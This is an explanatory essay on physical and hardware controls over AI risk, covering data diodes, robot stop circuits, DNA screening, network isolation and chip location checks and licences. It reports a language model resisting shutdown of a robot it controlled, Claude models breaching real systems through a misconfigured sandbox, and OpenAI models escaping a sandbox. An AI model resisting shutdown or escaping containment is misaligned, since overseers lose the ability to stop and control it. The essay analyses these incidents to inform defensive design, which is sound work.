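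A computer behind an inward-pointing diode can receive news, software and questions but can't send anything out. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes a terminal of this kind that runs its own AI model and receives data by broadcast. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on it, so they have a stake in the idea. The user has to sit at the terminal to read the answers. A service for people elsewhere also needs an outward connection, through which stolen weights could leave, so it still needs a cap even with a diode.

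One-way links are also awkward to use. The receiving computer normally acknowledges data and requests any missing pieces. It can't do this through a diode, so the sender has to repeat data or add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair the gaps.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level 5 buildings that run finished models, using data diodes and strict internal partitions. RAND considers the technology ready now, but recommends such centres only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their connectivity is limited, their software is fixed and few people are allowed inside. A company that updates its models every few weeks would struggle under those conditions.

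Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. But by October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its staff down, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little work into matching physical security. The prototype plans in Anthropic's *Previous goals* also included "green lines", which are limited remote connections into the isolated network. These are a sensible concession to people who have to work from somewhere else, but each connection has to be guarded.

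### Robots, vehicles and aircraft

An AI that steers a machine can hurt people only through motors, and motors need power. Industrial robots therefore have a stop circuit separate from the program that plans their movements. If someone presses the stop button or opens the safety gate, or if a cable is cut, the motors lose power and springs clamp the brakes that electricity had been holding open.

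Engineers call such a circuit safety-rated if it meets a standard for how rarely it may fail. Robots commonly need a circuit with less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation (about 114 years) and two channels, so that a single fault can't disable the stop. This is a modest target by aviation standards, and a simple circuit can meet it.

Where people and robots share a space, designers can limit how hard the robot is able to hit. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, treats the body as a spring. If $F$ is the largest permitted force, $k$ the stiffness of the part of the body and $\mu$ the combined effective mass of that part and the robot, the fastest safe speed is

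$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\mu}}$$

For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the specification's values give a speed limit of about 1.4 metres per second for contact with the hand and 0.6 for contact with the chest. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization added such limits to its main standard for industrial robots.

The force a robot applies is a good way to tell a nudge from a crushing blow, but it doesn't help when the harm comes from what the robot is holding. For example, pouring the wrong chemical into a flask takes no more force than pouring the right one.

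The wiring of an AI's stop button matters as much as the wiring of a factory guard. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog in a room with a large red button. Pressing the button was supposed to shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw someone press it, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. A stop button is not an interlock if it works through software that the AI can change. If the button had broken the circuit to the motors, the model could not have kept the robot running by changing the software.

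The same question arises with the Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robot arms and other equipment. Anthropic opened it to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. The standard can store safe limits on an arm's speed and angles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. An agent can use these limits, but the arm's own safety controller should enforce them too. European law is moving in the same direction, as the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027.

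Cutting the power works for machines that are safe when they stop. A car on a motorway may not be, and an aircraft in flight isn't. For these, engineers can use an arrangement called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the machine while a simple, thoroughly checked one stands by. A monitor continually assesses whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety, and switches control to it just before that would stop being possible.

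Take a car with an obstacle ahead, where the simple controller does nothing but brake. If the car is moving at speed $v$, brakes at a rate $a$ and needs a time $\tau$ to react, the monitor has to take over before the distance to the obstacle falls to

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second, with firm braking of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is about 37 metres. However complicated or unpredictable the AI that normally drives is, safety depends only on the monitor, the switch and the brakes. This applies Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a simple second gate to a moving machine.

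The monitor's weak point is measurement. A radar can measure the distance to a lorry fairly reliably, but recognising that a shape at the roadside is a child about to run out may take another AI model. The monitor would then lose its simplicity, which is most of the reason to trust it.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system works on the same principle. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could still pull up, the system rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began installing the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out during hard turns.

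Its designers wanted the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. Staying out of the way ranks above preventing collisions because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until a pilot who was paying attention would already have acted, so it rarely intervenes when it isn't needed.

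The F-16 system is software that the pilot can override, which is reasonable for a pilot who wants to live. An AI pilot with a mistaken goal might use the override, so a version adapted for an AI should keep both the override and the program's settings where the AI can't reach them.

### DNA synthesis

An AI model might help somebody design a dangerous virus or toxin, but making it usually requires synthetic DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Many of these companies screen orders with a program that compares the requested sequence with those of known toxins and dangerous organisms. Staff look into matches and check who the customer is.

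DNA is made of the same four building blocks whatever it encodes, so synthesizing a gene for a toxin uses the same reagents as synthesizing a gene for a harmless enzyme of the same length. No physical signal distinguishes the two the way airspeed tells a Cooper vane that a plane is flying, so a lock on DNA synthesis has to rely on software that reads the sequence.

Software that compares sequences can miss an unfamiliar one. Proteins, including many toxins, are chains of amino acids, and different chains can fold into similar shapes and do similar things. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used openly available AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. Screening programs that DNA companies use missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked with the programs' makers on repairs, after which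 the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to still work.

The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. Unlike a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot, an attacker who slips a sequence past a DNA company has to pay for it, give a delivery address, and then find out in a laboratory whether it does anything. The remaining 3 per cent is therefore less alarming than the same failure rate would be in a chatbot's classifier.

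A more serious weakness is that customers can buy DNA from suppliers that don't screen orders. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and make DNA themselves. An attacker might also obtain a natural sample of a pathogen and need no synthetic DNA. A hijacker who wanted to parachute from a 727 had far fewer alternatives to the rear stairs.

Rules could narrow this gap. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers in December 2025, and a US Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would make screening compulsory. A universal rule would do more than a slightly better screening program, because even the best program can't stop an order placed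 with a supplier that doesn't screen.

### When the harmful output looks like the harmless one

Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool serves good and bad purposes. A description of a flaw in a web server helps the server's owner repair the flaw and helps a criminal exploit it. Since both get the same text, $D$ in the inequality above is zero for any physical measurement of that text, and a lock can block criminals only by blocking owners at the same rate.

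A limit on outgoing data doesn't help either. A page of dangerous instructions is about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. The strictest cap in the table, which would delay a thief for two and a half years, would let that page through in a quarter of a second.

Persuasion is even harder to block with a physical lock. A message that frightens an elderly man into emptying his savings account may resemble an honest warning from his bank. The harm happens when he believes the message, and nothing physical lies between reading it and believing it. A bank could stop some frauds by delaying large transfers, but the bank controls that delay, and it would do nothing about a message meant to change his vote.

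Harmful and legitimate uses usually differ in who is asking and why, so companies fall back on checking customers. Even with those checks, security testers need models with reduced cyber safeguards, because they can't tell how dangerous a model is if it refuses to attack anything. The unrestricted ability therefore has to exist somewhere, and other controls have to protect that place.

### Disconnecting the network

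A lock can still limit where an AI agent's actions reach. An agent on a computer with no network connection can write an attack but can't launch it at anyone outside the building. The target's location is a physical fact, unlike the purpose of the code.

The difference between a missing cable and a setting became clear in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the three incidents to a test environment, run by an outside firm, that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they may have explained away signs that the systems were real. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence,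 the configuration of the environment.

OpenAI had already reported a different failure, in which its models used an unknown flaw to escape a properly sealed sandbox. Checking the settings would have prevented only Anthropic's incidents, while removing the cable would have prevented OpenAI's as well.

Anthropic now asks testers to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access, verify it before every test, and have the model try to break out under close supervision beforehand. It allows one outside connection, to the company's own servers where the model runs. Removing that connection would isolate the agent more fully, but Anthropic would have to copy the weights to the tester's building, giving a thief another place to steal them from. Keeping one narrow connection seems the better tradeoff.

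Isolation is much more limiting for everyday work. An agent needs a network to book travel, answer email or repair a website. Even some security tests need the internet, and for these Anthropic decides case by case whether a monitor could reliably stop the agent if it strayed.

Locks may do more good on the systems that an attacker wants to reach. A power station could send its readings out through a data diode, which would let engineers monitor it from anywhere but let no one outside send it commands over that link. This would work equally well against a person, a criminal's AI model or an agent that had escaped from a test, and nobody would have to judge whether a request was innocent. The operators could no longer make repairs remotely. They would also have to carry software updates in by hand and check them first, because an infected USB stick could bypass the diode. That is probably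 worth the trouble for a power station, but an online shop can't use the same lock because it has to accept orders from strangers.

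## What happens when limits are built into AI chips?

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips, and a leading model needs thousands of them. Unlike software, chips can't be copied or sent by email, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones. Chips therefore look like a good place for a lock. Nvidia has already tried to block cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, but the lock lasted about fourteen months.

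### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which Nvidia first sold for video games. They do many simple calculations at once, which also suits AI and cryptocurrency mining, where computers race to solve a numerical puzzle and the winner earns new coins. By early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any.

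Nvidia responded by limiting a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060. IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* explains that the card's driver, the software that controls it, checked for particular features of Ethereum's mining method. When it found them, it cut the mining speed by about half. The limit did not affect mining methods that worked differently, and Nvidia launched a separate product for miners.

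Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (a program stored on the card) prevented anyone from removing the limit. A limit in the driver alone would have been weak, because the owner of a computer can replace the driver. Handshakes of this kind generally rely on digital signatures. The card accepts only software that Nvidia has signed, and a miner who edits the limit out of the driver makes the signature invalid.

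Nvidia first said that the software could not be hacked to remove the limiter. It later told PC Gamer, more narrowly, that "end users" could not remove it from the driver (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). Neither claim covered Nvidia removing the limit by mistake, which it did in March 2021 by releasing a test driver, 470.05, that let some RTX 3060 cards mine Ethereum at full speed (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* notes that miners could still get the driver from other websites. The handshake did not block the driver because it was a genuine Nvidia release.

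The repair covered only new cards. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, cards shipped from mid-May required a newer driver. Existing owners could keep using the faulty driver indefinitely.

Nvidia extended the limiter to nearly all its other cards of that generation, and programmers worked to defeat it. Some mining programs recovered up to 70 per cent of full speed, and one used the remaining 30 per cent of the card's capacity to mine a second currency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it could restore full speed on some cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate*, 2022). Only two models remained limited, and twelve days later NiceHash had those running at 90 per cent, according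 to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

Nvidia's chip took part in the handshake, but much of the limiter was software. An error in one driver was enough to lift it, so it counts as an enforced software control by the definition used for the robot's gate. The Cooper vane responds to the airflow outside the aircraft, which a hijacker can't control, but the limiter had to recognise mining from the pattern of calculations, which miners could change because they wrote the programs.

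The miners had other advantages over a hijacker. They owned the cards, could experiment at home without risking prison, and could double their income if they succeeded. Once NiceHash had a method for bypassing the limiter, anyone could download it, which made it a class break. The limiter still cost miners money for much of the period in which it mattered, which ended when Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

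### Checking where a chip is

Most proposals to build limits into AI chips respond to smuggling. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but many arrive anyway. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, on the usual method. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000. A *Financial Times* investigation found that chips worth $1 billion reached China within three months.

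A location check would show whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. It uses a "landmark", a trusted server at a known address. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is answering, and sends it back. The landmark times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within $t$ seconds is no further away than

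$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Shenzhen, the Chinese city where vendors have openly sold restricted chips, is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply but can't make it seem closer. Of the quantities people have proposed measuring on AI chips, reply time is the most like the vane's airspeed. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and that people can fake them.

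Networks add their own delays, which make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as the best achievable accuracy. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait.

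The system would be fairly cheap. IAPS estimated that it needs 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Updating the chips' firmware might cost less than $1 million. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only version looked feasible on chips in the near future.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. It compares several methods and prefers timed signals, with physical inspections when the results are suspicious. It concludes that the checks would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that they have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

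Tracking a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese company can also rent computing power over the internet without smuggling any chips.

A location check also doesn't stop anything by itself, so it is closer to the warning light for the 727's stairs than to the vane. A chip that fails the check or never responds keeps working until an official investigates. A missing response is hard to interpret, because an honest owner may have switched the chip off or put it on the kind of isolated network used to protect model weights.

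### Licences that run out

An expiring licence would go further by stopping the chip from working when the licence ran out. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed a security module that would stop a chip from operating without valid firmware and, where required, a current licence. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, published the same month, described licences that would work even on a chip with no internet connection.

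The licence is a short signed message that names one chip and gives it an allowance of days or calculations. The chip checks the signature, then counts down. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows until its owner loads a new licence. Guessing a valid signature is practically impossible, like guessing the long random password described earlier, so an attacker would target the counter instead. If the owner can reset it by cutting the power or restoring an old copy of the chip's memory, the licence never runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore includes counters that can only move one way in its list of components whose security needs more research. A licence measured in days also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back.

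A shorter licence disables stolen chips sooner but gives honest customers less time if the licensing office breaks down. If a licence lasts $T$ days and honest customers renew halfway through, they always have at least $T/2$ days left, while a stolen chip works for up to $T$ days. With $T = 30$, the office has 15 days to recover from a failure or cyberattack before legitimate data centres begin to shut down. A one-day licence would stop stolen chips within a day, but the office would have only 12 hours to recover.

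The inequality for the Warsaw landing, $aH > nwL$, also describes this trade-off. Data centres need their chips continuously, so $n$ is large, and a licence that expired by mistake could shut down a hospital's or a bank's systems.

### Limits on linking chips

RAND's 2024 report also proposed a "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at full speed only with certain other chips. The aim was to let customers buy chips for modest purposes without letting them assemble a supercomputer.

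The limit would work because chips training a large model have to keep sharing their results. For a model with a trillion weights, one complete set of adjustments is two terabytes at two bytes per weight. A 900-gigabyte-per-second link could move that in about 2.2 seconds, while a one-gigabyte-per-second link would need 33 minutes. Real systems divide the traffic among many links, but slow connections still leave expensive chips idle.

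Like a cap on outgoing data, a fixed set acts on something measurable, and its designers could build part of it into the wiring. But a better algorithm can weaken such a limit by reducing the traffic that training needs. In 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips work separately and compare results about 500 times less often. In the example above, sharing the adjustments over the slow link once every 500 steps would add an average of four seconds per step. DiLoCo's first tests used small models, so that figure does not show that a trillion-weight model would train equally well.

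### A second processor in a sealed box

The most ambitious design is meant to enforce whatever rules people later agree on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in an enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can also read some of what happens inside the AI chip.

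The guarantee processor could only report on the AI chip's work in signed statements, or it could also enforce a rule, such as a maximum number of calculations for one training run. If rival countries agreed on a maximum, they could use the statements to check each other's compliance without handing over their models. Neither side would have to rely on the other's word, which is the strongest reason for wanting more than a location check.

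If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a wipe of the secret keys. The chip may still calculate, but it can no longer prove that it is following the rules. An optional, harsher response blows many microscopic fuses and permanently ruins the chip. A nuclear weapon's weak link works on the same principle, because damage leaves the weapon in a safe state.

False alarms would be expensive. If each enclosure had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of registering a knock or a cooling fault as an attack, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 100 chips a year. Wiping a chip's keys would do less harm than permanently disabling it, provided that someone could inspect the chip and issue new keys.

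Heat is another problem. AI chips run much hotter than most electronics, and an enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes keeping the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and make them. This would help if, say, two governments did not trust the same manufacturer. The enclosure and fuses are physical, but the rules are software, and a bug could let a forbidden training run go ahead. The hardware therefore protects the software rather than replacing it with something as simple as the Cooper vane's metal plate.

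The four proposals measure different things, and none of them measures purpose directly.

| Proposal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Distance from a landmark | Who is using the chip, and what for |
| Expiring licence | Time or calculations used | Harmful work by a licensed user |
| Limit on links | The number and speed of connections | Uses that need few chips, and training methods that share less data |
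| Guarantee processor | Data and instructions passing in and out | Harmful work that involves the same calculations as harmless work |

A guarantee processor has access to the most information and might be able to distinguish training a model from running one. But to distinguish an honest question from a criminal's, it would have to run a classifier on the text, and that classifier would have the same weaknesses as any other.

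### Attacks by the owner of the machine

All the proposals except a wired-in limit on links depend on secrets or programs that the chip's owner must not be able to alter. Ordinary server processors already have protected areas meant to hide data even from whoever runs the machine. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that exposed protected data or secret keys from these areas on Intel and AMD processors. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the others.

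Intel and AMD replied that the protections were not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access to the machine. That is reasonable when a customer rents a server in a guarded building and mainly fears hackers. It offers little reassurance to a regulator worried about smuggling, because a smuggler has physical access to the chips.

The attacks did not target the identity keys inside Nvidia's GPUs, though TEE.fail showed that forged proof from a server processor could undermine the protection of AI work on GPUs. If someone did copy a GPU's key, a computer in Malaysia could answer the landmark on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. The response time would be measured correctly, but the chip would appear to be in Malaysia.

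Giving every chip a different key limits the damage, because a thief would have to repeat the attack on each one. But the equipment costs $1,000 and can be reused, so separate keys would not deter someone smuggling 10,000 chips. Researchers have proposed adapting tamper-detecting enclosures to protect single chips, servers or whole racks. The guarantee processor could also sit close to fragile sensors, so that cutting towards it would probably trigger them. These ideas need substantial work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also warns that existing security components would become much more attractive targets if governments came to rely on them, so a good record in their current uses is weak evidence that they would withstand those attacks.

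Inspectors can partly address this without new technology by comparing the chips in a building with the list of chips that have been responding from it. If someone has moved a chip and is using a copy of its key to respond in its place, the inspectors can see that the chip is missing.

### The argument over kill switches

At the end of July 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to discuss alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. A few days later, a senior American official confirmed that the US was exploring better location tracking for AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia denied to the Chinese government that its chips contained the kind of tracking the US was considering asking for.

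That August, Nvidia published its case under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a chip, and a kill switch is a way to disable one remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company sees both as permanent flaws and a gift to hackers. Anyone who learned how to use a kill switch could turn off every chip that had one, including those in American hospitals and banks.

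Nvidia has an obvious interest in reassuring foreign customers, but the argument is still good. An attacker who stole the master key to a remote kill switch could do far more damage than the smuggling the switch was meant to prevent. That danger comes from many chips obeying the same remote command. Fuses that blow when someone cuts open their enclosure could not shut down a continent's data centres in an afternoon, unless software could also trigger them.

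Location checks are different, because a false answer to a landmark doesn't turn anything off. Opponents reply that any new feature gives attackers something new to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks could weaken the systems that use the chips. A poorly written update could do that, but the added risk depends on how much new code a check needs, and IAPS's researchers think current chips already have most of what is required.

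The Chip Security Act is a bill that would make exporters of advanced chips verify where the chips are. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause the group quotes says that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but it does not ban such mechanisms. (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The group is right, however, that Nvidia's arguments against kill switches are not arguments against this bill.

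Supporters also think that location checks would let the US sell more chips. Without them, officials have to choose between refusing exports to countries where smugglers operate and accepting that some of the chips will end up in China. Opponents fear the checks would reduce sales because foreign buyers would distrust chips that report their location and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Which effect would be larger depends partly on how good the Chinese chips are, and in 2025 Huawei's were still far behind American ones.

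### Who would hold the keys

An expiring licence is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it. If Nvidia signs the licences, one company can decide whether its customers' data centres run. If the US government signs them, customers abroad have to trust every future administration not to withhold licences in a trade dispute. Criminals can also bribe the signing office's staff, or threaten them as Cooper threatened the captain of Flight 305.

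Cryptographers can divide a signing key so that several holders have to cooperate. Suppose five organisations each have a share and any three can issue a licence. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief, the chance that a thief gets at least three is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00001$$

or about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single holder. The arrangement also survives the loss of any two shares. But the calculation needs the holders to be independent, and a government that has authority over all five can order them to cooperate. Putting the shares in several countries would help with that, though it would also let three countries block licences that the other two thought urgent.

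For location checks, CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US government run the landmarks, because chip companies would have a conflict of interest. It also recommends making one body responsible for recording where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. Smugglers currently benefit from the lack of such a record, because each company in the supply chain can blame the next.

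### What had come into force by late 2026

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A Senate version appeared the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved the bill, and by July 2026 supporters expected the Senate to include it in the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

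In mid-November it was still under consideration for the defence bill. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the draft would accept inspections, company statements or timed signals as ways of checking a chip's location. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

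Foster wants to go much further, with a law in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. He had already told Reuters, in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, that he wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Nvidia's objections to kill switches apply far better to this plan than to the Chip Security Act.

Nvidia then acted before Congress did. Since 2025 it has offered Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Before the location feature was released, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described it as an optional software update that would use signal delays. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the US, which are companies that rent out GPUs. It said the tool already covered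 more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg described the wider package as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

The announcement gave no starting date, and 100,000 is a small share of the millions of AI chips that Nvidia has sold. The requirement also covers only one kind of customer. A smuggler's shell company is unlikely to volunteer its location, but a neocloud that has secretly resold its chips may now have trouble explaining to an auditor why they are missing. This helps enforcement and leaves people to decide what to do next.

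### Chips already in use

A new lock doesn't affect chips that people already own. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, and data centres then keep the old chips for several more. Location checks can begin sooner, because much of what they need may already be inside current chips. IAPS has estimated that introducing them could take as little as six months. But smugglers can refuse a software update, as the owners of the first RTX 3060s could refuse a corrected driver.

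The Federal Aviation Administration had an easier job than regulators of AI chips because it could identify every airline that flew a 727 and hold it to a deadline. Regulators have no comparable list of AI chips, and smuggled chips are by definition outside their reach.

Flaws in the lock itself raise the same problem. Engineers can fix a guarantee processor's program with an update if its designers have provided a safe way to install one, but a flaw in the circuits remains until someone replaces the chip. If the flaw takes two years to discover and a new design takes three, chips made over five years could all have it.

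Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a job that takes $N$ chips today will take

$$N \times 2^{-t/8}$$

of the same chips after $t$ months. Training that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 156 in four years. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of five to fourteen months for each halving, so the answer could be anywhere from about 13 chips to about 930. Even the slowest rate would carry the job under a limit of 1,000 linked chips.

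This makes waiting for old chips to become a small minority less reassuring. If the total number of chips doubled every year and none wore out, those without a lock would fall to a sixteenth of the total in four years. At the eight-month rate, each could by then do 64 times as much of a given kind of training as it can today. The unlocked chips would matter less in the race to build the most capable model but would be more useful for reproducing a dangerous ability that the leading models had years earlier.

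Someone with an open-weight model doesn't need to train one from scratch. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. Five chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each could barely hold them, and an ordinary AI server contains eight. A limit on linking chips strict enough to stop someone from running that model would also stop a small company from using a single server.
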